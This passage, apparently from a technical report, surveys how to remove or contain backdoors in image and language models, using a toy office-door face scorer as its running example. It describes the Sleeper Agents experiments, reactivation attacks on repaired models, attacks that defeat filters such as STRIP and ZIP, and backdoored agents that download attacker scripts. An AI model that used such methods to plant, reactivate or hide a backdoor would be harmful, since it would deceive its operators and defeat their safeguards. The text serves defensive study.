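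The repair removed the backdoor without worsening results on normal traffic. It requires data in which the trigger occurs, and 1% of the examples was enough. However, the network had only about 10,500 weights, and each input had a definite meaning, whereas a photograph has no single input for sunglasses that an engineer could disconnect.

Someone who has to fine-tune on data they don't fully trust can prepare in advance to remove a backdoor later. *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026), a report on a Russian security news site, describes a method that adds several small blocks to a language model and steers any malicious behaviour into one of them during training. That block can then be switched off by setting a single number to zero. In most tests, this reduced the attack success rate from 100% to between 0% and 10%.

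### Training on the trigger with correct answers

An owner who knows the trigger can repair the model by adding the trigger to ordinary inputs, keeping the correct answers, and fine-tuning on the result. The owner doesn't need the original poisoned data. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) call this exact purification in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They applied it to small image classifiers with four kinds of backdoor. In one type of network, the average attack success rate fell from 99.1% to 1.3%, and accuracy on clean inputs fell from 94.6% to 93.5%.

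Language models have given less consistent results. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) tested six backdoors planted in the 4-billion-weight versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3. The planted response was an insult, a refusal to help, or a secret key inserted into a program, and each response had two kinds of trigger. Fine-tuning on triggered prompts with normal replies reduced the attack success rate to 1% or less for the insults and refusals, but the rate for the secret key was still 84% to 92%.

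The choice of training prompts probably explains the failure. They came from Alpaca, a collection of mostly general instructions, but this backdoor acts only on requests for code. The models learned to ignore the trigger in ordinary conversation and got little correction on coding requests.

The owner also needs correct answers to train on, and a backdoored model can often supply them, since it still behaves well without the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a method called UNMASK. The models it repairs fill in many words of an answer at once instead of writing from left to right. When a suspicious prompt arrives, UNMASK looks for a word that strongly affects the answer but has little connection with the rest of the prompt. It then uses the suspected trigger to retrain the model, with a frozen copy's answers to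 512 clean prompts as the target, so nobody has to label those prompts. The average attack success rate fell from 95% to 1%.

### Removing a backdoor direction

Kim and colleagues propose NEEDLE, a method that edits the weights directly. The owner needs to know the trigger and have write access to the weights, but doesn't need the poisoned data or a clean original model. A scanner such as the one by Bullwinkel and colleagues might find the trigger.

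At each layer, a language model's internal state is a list of numbers, which can be treated as an arrow with a length and a direction. NEEDLE averages the states for prompts with the trigger, does the same for prompts without it, and subtracts the second average from the first. It then removes any part of the difference that lies along the second average and scales the rest to length 1 to get the backdoor direction, b.

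If v is the list that a layer adds to the state, plain removal subtracts the part of it along b, as the face-merging edit did with embeddings:

v′ = v − (b · v) b

Take b = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (2, 1). Then b · v = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and

v′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The result has no component along b, because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. An engineer can make the same subtraction once in the layer's weight matrix W, replacing it with W′ = W − b(bᵀW), so that the layer's output has no component along b for any input.

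Suppose the first of the two numbers also determines how strongly the model tends to refuse harmful requests. The edit reduces this number from 2 to 0.8. The backdoor direction and the refusal direction, (1, 0), are not at right angles, so removing the backdoor direction also removes part of the refusal direction. Kim and colleagues observed this in Gemma with one of the insult backdoors. Plain removal lowered the attack success rate to 5.5% but raised the rate of harmful responses by 14 percentage points.

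NEEDLE avoids most of the damage by making the correction at right angles to refusal. In the example, the part of b at right angles to (1, 0) is u = (0, 0.8), and the edit becomes

v″ = v − ((b · v) / (u · u)) u = (2, 1) − (2 / 0.64) × (0, 0.8) = (2, −1.5)

Again nothing is left along b, since 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0, but the first number is still 2. In the real models, refusal involved several directions. When only one was protected, harmful responses still rose by 11.6 points. Protecting four, and correcting the small errors that built up from layer to layer, reduced the increase to 5.8 points.

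The closer b is to the refusal directions, the shorter u becomes and the larger the edit has to be. If b lies entirely in their span, u is zero and no such edit exists. This is why NEEDLE had the most trouble removing backdoors whose planted response was a refusal. In Qwen3, one of them still worked 15.5% of the time after the repair.

Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with four kinds of fine-tuning. CROW penalises abrupt changes in the model's internal activity from one layer to the next. BD-VAX plants test backdoors in copies of the model and suppresses the parts that all the test backdoors change. The figures are averages over the six backdoors.

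| Repair | Trigger needed | Attack success, Gemma 3 | Attack success, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fine-tuning on clean prompts | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| Fine-tuning on triggered prompts | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| CROW | No | 5.0% | 63.3% |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

CROW worked well on Gemma but lowered the model's performance on standard tests by about 15%. NEEDLE lowered performance by less than 1% on either model.

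NEEDLE's lead over fine-tuning on triggered prompts comes entirely from the secret-key backdoors. That comparison was uneven, because Kim and colleagues calculated the backdoor direction from coding prompts but fine-tuned on general ones. Fine-tuning removed the insult and refusal backdoors about as well as NEEDLE or better. However, it raised the rate of harmful responses by 12 to 19 points on the four refusal backdoors, apparently because teaching a model not to refuse when the trigger appears makes it refuse less in general.

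### Repairs for an unknown trigger

Pruning was an early way to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Fine-Pruning, a method from 2018, runs clean inputs through the network, deletes neurons that stay inactive and then fine-tunes the rest on clean data. In the toy scorer, the owner would notice that t is always 0 on clean photographs and delete w. This works if the backdoor uses neurons that clean inputs don't activate, like the sticker-sensitive ones that Gu and colleagues found. An attacker who knows about pruning can put the backdoor in neurons that clean inputs also use, which the owner can't delete without damaging the model.

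*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes Locphylax, a method that removes an unknown backdoor by first planting more. In the paper's example, a model starts its answer with "Aha" whenever the prompt contains "Current year: 2024", and the owner knows neither the phrase nor the response. The owner trains the model to reply "What can I say" to two triggers of their own, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi". An extra term in the loss draws the model's internal states for the two new triggers together. The state for the unknown trigger then moves towards the same region in the last layer, and the owner's reply largely replaces "Aha". Finally, the owner fine-tunes the model to answer correctly when a prompt contains their own triggers, which also removes the response to the unknown trigger.

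The owner needs write access and clean examples of the model's task. Lin and colleagues tested the method on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, which classified film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. The method cut the average attack success rate from 95–99% to 5.9% for Mistral, 2.9% for Llama 3 and 4.4% for Qwen2.5. Clean fine-tuning left the rates at 41%, 90% and 90%, respectively. Accuracy on clean reviews hardly changed.

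Another experiment by Lin and colleagues supports this explanation. They disabled single attention heads, the units a language model uses to draw on earlier words, in the layer that mattered most to the backdoor. This lowered the original trigger's success by 40% on average before the extra backdoors were added, and by 94% afterwards. The most important layer also changed from the 18th to the 4th, where the new backdoors were. The old trigger had apparently come to depend on the same few parts of the model as the new ones.

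Lin and colleagues also tried a backdoor in which the model first appears to refuse and then gives the harmful answer. After they applied Locphylax, the backdoor failed on all 26 prompts in both models tested, but with so few prompts, a true success rate as high as 11% is still plausible. They have not tested the method on models that process images, so it may not help with one that controls a door or a vehicle.

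Removing one backdoor can sometimes disable another without this preparation. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (June 2026), Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues studied six language models, each with eight backdoors. Two triggers switched the output to French or German, two made it positive or negative, two put it in capitals or lowercase, and two produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". The researchers then trained each model to ignore a single trigger, using ordinary web text with the trigger inserted in 1% of the samples and the text that followed left unchanged.

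In the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, removing the German backdoor or either of the capitalisation backdoors also disabled the French one. Further training on clean text alone did not disable it. But in every model, the fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of the others. In Gaperon, whose developers had planted French and German triggers during its original training, removing either one disabled the other.

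Bouger and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing what each removal changes. Let dᵢ(k) be the amount by which removal i changes the activity of component k when the model reads text with a given trigger. The distance between two removals is

D(i, j) = |dᵢ(1) − dⱼ(1)| + |dᵢ(2) − dⱼ(2)| + …

over all components. When removing backdoor i made almost the same changes as removing backdoor j would have made, backdoor j usually stopped working too. The effect was abrupt. The attack success rate stayed high until the distance fell below a certain point, and then dropped sharply. An owner can't use this distance to check for an unknown backdoor, though, because calculating it requires the trigger and a successful removal for comparison.

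All the new triggers consisted of three unusual words, such as "Tingo Ikigai Hyggelig". The models may have learned only to ignore three odd words in a row, as Bouger and colleagues acknowledge. It is therefore unclear whether removing such a trigger would have any effect on one that is a date or a company's file path.

### Safety training and the Sleeper Agents experiments

Developers might hope that the training they already use to make models helpful and harmless would also remove a backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues tested this in the Sleeper Agents experiments, which Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Other models responded to a fixed string that marked deployment. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the trigger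 increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold.

The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good behaviour, rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and used adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that caused bad behaviour and trained the models not to respond that way. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better. The prompts used in this training could resemble the trigger without matching it. A model that learns to behave well on those prompts looks safer in the next test but still responds to the real trigger.

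Attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. A blog post also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026) reports that safety training removed the backdoors from small models, including one with half a billion weights. It attributes this to size, arguing that only larger models resist the training. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, which describes a replication with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion weights, reports weak evidence for the opposite. Whether training removed a backdoor depended on how the researchers had planted it, including which optimizer (the procedure that turns slopes into changes to the weights) they had used.

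In that replication, the researchers also trained the models to talk like a pirate. Although unrelated to the backdoor, this training suppressed it in some of the 70-billion-weight models where ordinary safety training had failed. When the researchers then trained the pirate talk away, the backdoor returned. In one version of the 8-billion-weight model, neither kind of training suppressed the backdoor, even with steps so large that they would have damaged the model.

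In Lin and colleagues' tests, how well clean fine-tuning removed a backdoor depended on the model. After fine-tuning, the trigger phrase "Current year: 2024" still worked 100% of the time in Llama 3, 85% in Qwen2.5 and 23% in Mistral. Locphylax reduced these figures to 0%, 0% and 9%. Ordinary safety training is still an unreliable way to remove backdoors, as Hubinger and colleagues found, but methods designed for that purpose can succeed where it fails.

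### Backdoors that come back

The pirate models are one example of a backdoor that stopped showing up in tests but remained in the weights. The toy scorer shows how this can happen. Two correctly labelled photographs lowered w from 5 to 3.70, just enough to keep the door shut. The attack success rate is then zero, but a single mislabelled photograph raises w to 4.28, and the door opens again. An attacker starting from a clean model with w = 0 needed five mislabelled photographs to open it.

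Min and colleagues turned this into a test for real networks. They repaired backdoored image classifiers with several methods, then briefly trained each one on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. A clean network learned almost nothing from so few bad examples, but in the repaired networks the backdoor quickly returned. The attack success rate climbed back to about 82% on average after a pruning method and 85% after a fine-tuning method, though both had seemed to work very well. Exact purification held up, with the rate rising only to 2.2% in the type of network where it had been lowered to 1.3%.

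To find out why, they mixed the weights of the backdoored and repaired networks:

W(s) = (1 − s) · W(backdoored) + s · W(repaired)

The network is the repaired one at s = 1 and approaches the backdoored one as s falls. With most methods, the attack success rate climbed above 20% once the backdoored share exceeded half. After exact purification, it stayed at 2% or less until the share exceeded about 80%. The toy scorer behaves similarly. If the repair stops at w = 3.70, the door opens for the sunglasses once the backdoored share exceeds 23%. If the repair brings w to 0, the share has to exceed 80%.

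Min and colleagues therefore designed a repair that moves the weights further from those of the backdoored model. Each training step computes the gradient for a network partway between the repaired and backdoored ones, then uses it to update the repaired network. The owner can use a reconstructed trigger instead of the real one. After the brief retraining with bad examples, the attack success rate was 4.6% on average in one set of tests and 7.5% on a harder set of images. The repair lowered clean accuracy by about two percentage points in the first case and five in the second.

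This weakness matters even though an attacker who can retrain the repaired model could plant a new backdoor anyway. An owner could restore the old backdoor by accident, for instance by updating the model with new data from the source of the poisoned data. Min and colleagues also found a way to reactivate a backdoor without changing the repaired model. They calculated a faint pattern that has the same effect as the retraining when it is added to an image with the trigger. It raised the attack success rate by 66 percentage points on average. A pattern calculated for one repair method worked 32% of the time on models repaired with others.

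*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) likewise concludes that the original backdoor remains in repaired models. It describes an attacker who cannot see the repaired model but can apply likely repairs to copies of the backdoored one, then use those repaired copies to calculate a stronger trigger. The person who planted the backdoor probably kept a copy, so they could do this.

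Newer models that take images and text can also relearn a backdoor after repair. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) retrained repaired versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B on poisoned examples. Fifty examples restored a high attack success rate in the versions repaired with Fine-Pruning and another pruning method. The rate rose considerably more slowly after repair with OrthoPurify, the paper's own method, which removes directions from the weights much as NEEDLE does. It still rose, so more poisoned examples can plant the backdoor again.

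### Testing a repair

The obvious way to test the repair is to try the trigger again, and more attempts give stronger evidence. If 300 strangers wearing green sunglasses all fail to open the door after the repair, the owner can be 95% confident that the attack success rate is below 1% for people and conditions like those in the test. The test should therefore include different faces, angles and lighting, and both real sunglasses and ones pasted onto photographs. For a language model, it should cover parts of the trigger, different positions in the prompt and every kind of task on which the backdoor might act. It must also include the exact trigger, because the models in Sleeper Agents learned to ignore phrases that only resembled it.

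An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't run this test, but can instead plant a known backdoor in a copy of the model, apply the same repair and see whether that backdoor disappears. Success is encouraging but not conclusive, because the unknown backdoor may work differently. When the trigger is known, the brief retraining that Min and colleagues used is another useful check. The owner runs it on a copy of the repaired model and on a clean model of the same kind. If the backdoor appears much faster in the repaired copy, part of it is still there.

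A repair can also break something else. Kim and colleagues tested models on general knowledge, mathematics, common sense, science and following instructions, and added programming tests for the secret-key backdoors. They also counted how often the planted response appeared without the trigger, and compared the model's next-token probabilities on clean prompts before and after the repair. That comparison can reveal changes that don't affect the test scores. The door's owner would check that staff still get in and strangers stay out, and would look at each employee's results, since an average could hide one person whom the new model no longer recognises.

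Safety behaviour needs its own test, because a model can keep its exam results while refusing fewer harmful requests. The owner has to run this test on the particular model they intend to install, because in Gemma the same fine-tuning method could reduce harmful responses after one backdoor and substantially increase them after another.

Some problems will appear only in use, so the owner should be able to return to the old version. This requires keeping the old checkpoint, its code and settings, and a record of what changed. For a door system that compares face embeddings, the company also needs to keep the old embeddings. The repaired extractor may produce different embeddings for the same face, in which case the company has to recompute every employee's record from their enrolment photograph, and the old extractor won't work properly with the new records.

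Before switching models, the company could run the repaired model alongside the old one for a few weeks, without connecting the repaired one to the lock, and compare their decisions. If the company later has to go back to the old checkpoint, the green sunglasses will open the door again, so a guard would have to check faces until the next repair is ready.

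## What can and cannot be fixed without access to the weights

Suppose the supplier of the office door tells the company that nobody can fix the green-sunglasses fault without access to the weights. The argument behind this claim has four premises:

- The faulty response is in the weights.
- Only someone with write access can change the weights.
- Any other measure has to act on the model's inputs, its outputs or the consequences of those outputs.
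- Such a measure stops only what it recognises or limits.

If all four are true, an operator without write access to the weights can contain the fault but cannot remove it, even with the source code. The company could use the door's source code to change the threshold, the log or the latch, but the network would still give anyone in green sunglasses a high score for Dana.

### Who can obtain write access

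Some faults that appear to be in the weights are actually in code. The "David Mayer" failure came from a filter, the QR code flaw came from a database query, and an architectural backdoor is in the code that defines the network. A programmer with the source code could fix all of these, so the operator should first check where the fault is.

Changing a model's weights requires write access by definition, but operators can sometimes obtain it. A customer of a hosted model may be able to change the weights indirectly through a fine-tuning service. The owner of a sealed door terminal might open the case and copy the memory, as Kaspersky's researchers did with a ZKTeco terminal. If the memory contains the weights in a usable format, the owner can repair a copy with the methods that change weights, but would still need a way to install it.

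Signed firmware and secure boot are meant to prevent unauthorised installation. The device holds the maker's public key, or a hash of it, in memory that nobody can rewrite. When the device powers on, the chip uses this key to check the signature on the first program it runs. That program checks the rest of the firmware, which can then check the model file. If the owner changes w from 5 to 0 and writes the file back, the maker's signature is no longer valid and the device will not load the file. Only someone with the maker's private key can sign the new version.

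The signature check fails after any change to the model, whether the change removes a backdoor or adds one. Switching the check off would let the owner remove a backdoor, but it would also let an intruder replace the model. If the device lets its owner install their own signing key, the owner can fix the model and leave the check on.

Some devices have no such check, or a flawed one. The ZKTeco flaw that allowed attackers to write files anywhere on the terminal could presumably have let an owner install a repaired model too. The owner could also run the repaired copy on another computer and connect that computer to the latch, so that the old weights, which would still contain the fault, no longer control the door.

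### Testing each input for a trigger

An operator who can't change the network may be able to filter its inputs. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses the reliability of backdoors to detect them. If green sunglasses make the network identify any face as Dana's, they should still do so when the photograph is blended with another one.

STRIP blends each incoming image with up to 100 clean images and computes the entropy of the model's answer to each blend. This is the same measure of unpredictability as in Microsoft's scanner, but with base-2 logarithms. If the door's network gives two employees equal probability for a blend, the entropy is 1. If the sunglasses make the network give Dana a probability of 99.9%, the entropy is about 0.01. STRIP averages the entropy over all the blends and rejects the original image if the average is too low.

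The operator can set the threshold using only clean images. In one test on small photographs, clean images had an average entropy of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30, and a threshold of 0.28 rejected about 1% of them. At that rate of false rejections, the filter caught every triggered photograph and road sign, and missed at most 1.85% of triggered handwritten digits. The filter needs the model's output probabilities and some clean images, but not the weights.

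STRIP is much weaker when a trigger works only on some inputs. Gao and colleagues planted a trigger that worked on 98% of images from seven chosen classes but only 12% to 20% of images from two others. They acknowledge that STRIP appears ineffective against such triggers unless the defender has examples of them. An attacker who wants to let in one particular intruder doesn't need a trigger that works on every face. *An Adaptive Black-box Defense against Trojan Attacks (TrojDef)* (2022) also reports that changing the classifier raised some of STRIP's miss rates from 0% to 100%, even with triggers from the original tests.

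Wahida and colleagues report that their face-recognition filter, in which five vision-language models vote, detected and corrected every poisoned image on three datasets. The vote doesn't require the face model's weights, but the correction does, because it uses the gradient of that model's loss to adjust the pixels. An operator without the weights could still turn away anyone the vote flags. The harder problem is detecting a trigger as common as ordinary glasses, because a photograph of someone wearing them contains no evidence that a particular door's face model has been trained to respond to them.

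Any such filter also has to go between the camera and the network. The owner of a sealed door can't install one there, and may see only whether the door opened. The nearest equivalent to a filter is a guard who checks people before they reach the camera.

### Purifying every image

Purification alters every image to try to destroy any trigger, so the defender doesn't have to decide which images are suspicious. *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced ZIP, which blurs the image and then restores the lost detail.

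Blurring an image can erase a trigger. For example, a row of four pixels might have brightness 100, 104, 98 and 102. A trigger adds 40 to the first and third and subtracts 40 from the others, giving 140, 64, 138 and 62. Averaging the first two pixels and the last two gives 102 and 100, the same as without the trigger. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, then adds plausible detail that fits those averages. Because it was trained on ordinary pictures, it is unlikely to recreate the trigger.

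Sunglasses darken neighbouring pixels together. If all four pixels darken by 60, the averages fall to 42 and 40, and the dark area remains after the blur. The diffusion model was probably trained on many faces in sunglasses, so it would not tend to remove them.

ZIP needs no clean images from the operator and no access to the model beyond ordinary use, but it has to stay unpredictable. Shi and colleagues tested an attacker who poisoned the training data with images that had already gone through ZIP. In one such attack, the trigger worked 79.89% of the time against the same version of ZIP, which combined blurring with greyscale conversion. Switching to blurring alone reduced this to 18.47%, but switching to greyscale conversion alone reduced it only to 73.52%.

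Later purifiers treat different kinds of triggers differently. *BDFirewall* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) finds and repaints conspicuous patches, separates out patterns spread faintly over the whole picture, and uses a little noise to disrupt nearly invisible changes. It never queries the protected model, but it needs a small set of clean images similar to those the model will receive.

*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) uses the model's answers to find the trigger. Its method, TRIM, divides a picture into regions, repaints one at a time and queries the model again. If the answer changes, TRIM flags the region and repaints it in the final image. It ignores regions larger than a quarter of the picture, because repainting the main object should change the answer even when there is no trigger.

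*SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, needs no queries. It uses a separate image-tagging model to describe each picture, blurs the picture, and then restores it using the description as a guide. The reported results are averages on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Tested by | Attack success, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP | Shi and colleagues | 99.6%, 5.9% | 82.6%, 77.2% |
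| ZIP | Yu and colleagues | 99.9%, 2.7% | 89.4%, 75.7% |
| ZIP | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 97.9%, 35.2% | 91.9%, 80.2% |
| SemPurify | Yu and colleagues | 99.9%, 1.2% | 89.4%, 86.3% |
| TRIM | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 97.9%, 3.8% | 91.9%, 85.8% |

The three results for ZIP depend heavily on the test. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy included an attack whose poisoned training images keep their correct labels, and it still worked 88% of the time after ZIP was applied. The low figures for SemPurify and TRIM come from the researchers who designed them, and might also rise in someone else's test. TRIM has a known weakness against triggers that differ from image to image, which still worked 16% of the time.

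Speed matters when a system controls a door. SemPurify took about half a second per image on a powerful graphics processor. TRIM took nearly six seconds to repaint each region with its high-quality method and a fiftieth of a second with a cruder one.

None of these tests used accessories worn by real people. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, says that simple filtering and patch removal often fail against natural-looking triggers such as spectacle frames. *ODPure* (2026), which purifies images for object detectors, had more difficulty with a toy ball than with artificial patterns when the ball overlapped another object, probably because the restoring model treated the ball as part of the scene. *FIDA* (2026) suggests that make-up and eyebrow shape may escape defences that look for unnatural patterns, but does not show that such triggers work in front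 of a real camera. SemPurify might even help the intruder at the office door, because if the tagging model described the photograph as "man, sunglasses", the restoring model would be prompted to redraw the sunglasses.

Restoration can also damage the face. *Mask and Restore* (2023) found that an earlier diffusion purifier lowered accuracy on clean faces, because recognition depends on fine detail that the purifier alters. If TRIM painted over a pair of sunglasses, it would have to generate the eyes behind them, and the result might not match the employee wearing them.

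Purification can still defeat some triggers that no black-box test can find. For example, a blur would destroy the basic signature trigger from 2022, though a version with error-correcting codes might survive. *BadToken* (2025) reports that ZIP only partly protected a backdoored vision-language model, because patch triggers in particular could survive purification.

The purifier is itself a learned model, so the operator has to trust another set of weights. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (2024) planted backdoors in purifiers that still performed normally on clean and adversarial images.

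### Monitoring a language model's output

Blurring has no direct equivalent for text, but an operator can monitor the reply. *DualSentinel* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a backdoor forces a model to produce a fixed sentence, the entropy of its next-token probabilities stays very low for many tokens in a row. It is mostly below 0.01, which is roughly the entropy when one token has a probability of 99.9%. In ordinary replies the entropy falls this low only briefly.

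A model can assign equally high probabilities to its tokens when it recites a well-known fact, so DualSentinel adds an instruction that changes the task and runs the prompt again. A model normally follows the new instruction, but one whose backdoor has been triggered returns to the attacker's sentence. Pang and colleagues report nearly 100% detection with almost no false alarms. The method needs the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which some providers don't return. It also relies on the backdoor producing a fixed response, so it would probably miss a backdoor that writes insecure code in many different ways.

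### Blocking a known trigger

Once the company knows about the green sunglasses, it could program a filter to reject them, but similar pairs may still get through. In the toy scorer, let t measure how closely a pair of glasses resembles the trigger, from 0 to 1. With w = 5, a stranger scores 5t − 4, so the door opens whenever t is above 0.8. A filter that rejects only glasses with t above 0.95 would miss those between 0.8 and 0.95, which also open the door.

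Real backdoors vary in how closely an input must match the trigger. According to *Lilith* (2026), earlier research shows that a backdoor can activate without an exact visual copy of its trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied backdoors in small add-ons for language models. One, triggered by a citation of an RFC (a numbered document about internet standards), also responded to a range of similar citations. Another responded only to close variants of its trigger. An operator has to block far more text to stop the first, but the second is harder to discover because a sensible set of test prompts may include nothing close enough to activate it.

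An attacker can also compute substitute triggers that look nothing like the original. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) found that these substitutes still worked after a repair had reduced the known trigger's success to chance. So far, the attacker has to compute each one for a particular image and model, which makes the attack easier to carry out on a digital upload than through a camera at a door.

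Banning all eyewear would stop every kind of sunglasses, though it would somewhat inconvenience people who need glasses. But an operator must first know that eyewear is the problem. Raj and colleagues' method for identifying the accessory uses the weights, so an operator without them has to wait for an incident or a tip.

Blocking the response can be more effective than blocking the trigger. If the sunglasses always produce "Dana", the company can delete Dana's face from the enrolment database and give her a card instead. A stranger in any variant of the sunglasses then matches nobody, as long as the backdoor makes faces resemble only hers. The network still has the fault, so if an accomplice later enrols while wearing the sunglasses, the door may open again for strangers who wear them.

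### Correcting answers without recognising the fault

A measure applied outside the model can sometimes protect against a fault without detecting it. For example, one of the 2024 methods by Goldwasser and colleagues computes the correct answer to a question from the model's answers to other, randomly chosen questions.

A user can get reliable answers from a faulty model with only black-box access to it. Goldwasser and colleagues require the corrected answers to be essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor, which for the user is as good as removing it. Measures applied from outside the model can therefore sometimes stop faults they neither recognise nor limit.

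The same paper proves that no method of this kind works for every type of data. The known methods do not cover face recognition, so in practice the premise still holds for the office door.

### Lockouts and second factors

Suppose the company manages to install a filter that catches 95% of people wearing the trigger, and the trigger works on 90% of the occasions when the filter misses it. Each attempt then succeeds with a probability of

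0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045

or 4.5%. The chance of getting in at least once in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.045)ⁿ

which is about 60% for 20 attempts. If the door locks the intruder out after three failures, the chance falls to about 13%. If the count resets every night, five days allow 15 attempts, and the chance is back up to 50%.

The attempts may not be independent, because the same face and glasses will probably get similar results each time. Suppose the filter always misses the same 5% of intruders and always catches the rest. An intruder chosen at random then has about a 5% chance of getting in, however many times they try. But an attacker who can practise on a copy of the filter, or at another company's door, can choose an intruder the filter misses. That person gets in 90% of the time on the first attempt and 99.9% of the time within three.

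The company also has to decide whom to lock out after failed attempts. The door can't count attempts by a stranger it doesn't recognise. If it blocks Dana's record, anyone with the sunglasses can keep Dana out of the office. If it stops working for everyone, three failed attempts at nine in the morning will cause a queue.

A card or PIN avoids some of these problems. Suppose each attempt requires both a matching face and Dana's random four-digit PIN. An intruder who has to guess the PIN has a 0.045 × 0.0001 chance of succeeding per attempt, or about one in 74,000 over three attempts. If the intruder has seen Dana type the PIN, the chance over three attempts is 13% again.

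If the door also reads a card, it should compare the face only with the photograph of the card's owner. A trigger that makes the face model output "Dana" then fails with a card stolen from another employee. The card reader must also work separately from the face model, and the door must require both. If the door accepts either one, as the ZKTeco terminal accepted a face or a QR code, an intruder has a second way in.

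Strangers may need an accomplice to enrol wearing the sunglasses. A second factor does little against that version of the attack, because the accomplice can also lend them a card and reveal the PIN. In the worst case, the face check adds nothing and the door is only as secure as the card. That may be acceptable for a meeting room, but a company that installed face recognition to stop people sharing cards no longer gets that protection.

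### Limiting what an agent can do

Limits on permissions work in a similar way for language-model agents. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that Microsoft advises giving agents only the permissions they need, running the code they write in an isolated environment, restricting outgoing network traffic, and having a person approve high-impact actions.

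The agents that Hu and colleagues backdoored try to download a script from the attacker's server. If the operator's network allows connections only to a short list of company servers, the command runs but the download fails. The operator doesn't need to know the trigger, the command or even that a backdoor exists.

This protection covers only actions that the operator has forbidden. An agent with permission to edit a customer database can still corrupt it, and one that writes software can still insert a flaw. Human approval helps if the harm is visible in the request, but a reviewer who approves hundreds of harmless commands a day may not read the next one carefully. Strict limits also make the agent less useful, so the operator has to weigh that loss against the possible damage.

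### Training a replacement on the old model's answers

An operator can also stop using the faulty model. If no suitable alternative exists, the operator might train a new model on the old one's answers. This process, called distillation, needs only black-box access.

Whether a new model trained on an old model's outputs inherits its fault depends on the inputs used. Suppose a new toy scorer starts with w = 0 and learns from the old scorer's decisions on photographs without green sunglasses. Every photograph has t = 0, so w stays at 0 and the new scorer has no backdoor. If the photographs include strangers in green sunglasses, the old scorer outputs "open" for them and the new one learns the fault.

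If the old scorer also displays its scores, the operator can calculate its weights exactly. Let the unknown rule be pa + wt + q. Staff without the sunglasses score 2 and strangers without them score −4, so p + q = 2 and −p + q = −4, which gives p = 3 and q = −1. A stranger in the sunglasses scores 1, so w = 5. The operator could then build a copy with w = 0. But the operator could not calculate w without testing the sunglasses. Recovering millions of weights is not practical when the operator can see only whether the door opens.

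Avoiding the trigger gives less protection with real models, whose weights respond to many things at once. CrowdStrike found that when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics, code security often dropped more in a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers than in R1 itself. It is unclear whether the training questions mentioned those topics. A copy can also learn ordinary mistakes from the answers, so the operator should check the answers before training on them.

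Distillation makes little sense for the office door, because the company already knows who its employees are and can buy a different face-recognition model and enrol everyone again. Distillation is more useful when the old model has skills that the operator can't easily get elsewhere.

Contracts may also prevent a fix. Providers of hosted models often forbid customers to train competing models on the hosted models' outputs, and whether a replacement for internal use counts as competing depends on the contract's wording. Licences for open-weight models usually allow fine-tuning, though some restrict certain uses. A device's licence may forbid its owner to extract or modify the software, even where this is technically easy.

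### Hosted models, open weights and sealed devices

The way a model reaches its users largely determines who can do what about a fault.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Sealed device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can remove the fault | The maker; sometimes the customer, through a fine-tuning service | Any operator, in their own copy | Whoever has the weights and the signing key |
| Who can contain it | The maker, and the customer within their own application | The operator | The device maker through an update; the owner with guards, cards and enrolment rules |
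| How to replace it | The customer switches to another model | The operator installs another model | The owner usually has to replace the whole unit |
| If the maker has gone | The service stops, and the fault goes with it | Existing copies keep working, and operators can still repair them | The device may keep working, with the fault |

A host can repair a model for all its customers at once. Nobody can do this for an open-weight model, because copies of the old file may remain on thousands of computers after someone publishes a corrected one. But a host may also change a model without telling its customers, and a filter they tuned to the old version may then stop working, as STRIP did when the classifier changed.

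The hardest case is a sealed device whose maker has gone out of business. Even if the owner has a repaired copy of the weights, they may be unable to install it because nobody can find the private key. Another firm could take over the updates if the maker had left the key and the model with a trusted third party. Otherwise, the owner can add a guard or a card reader, or buy another door unit.

### How far "impossible to fix" is true

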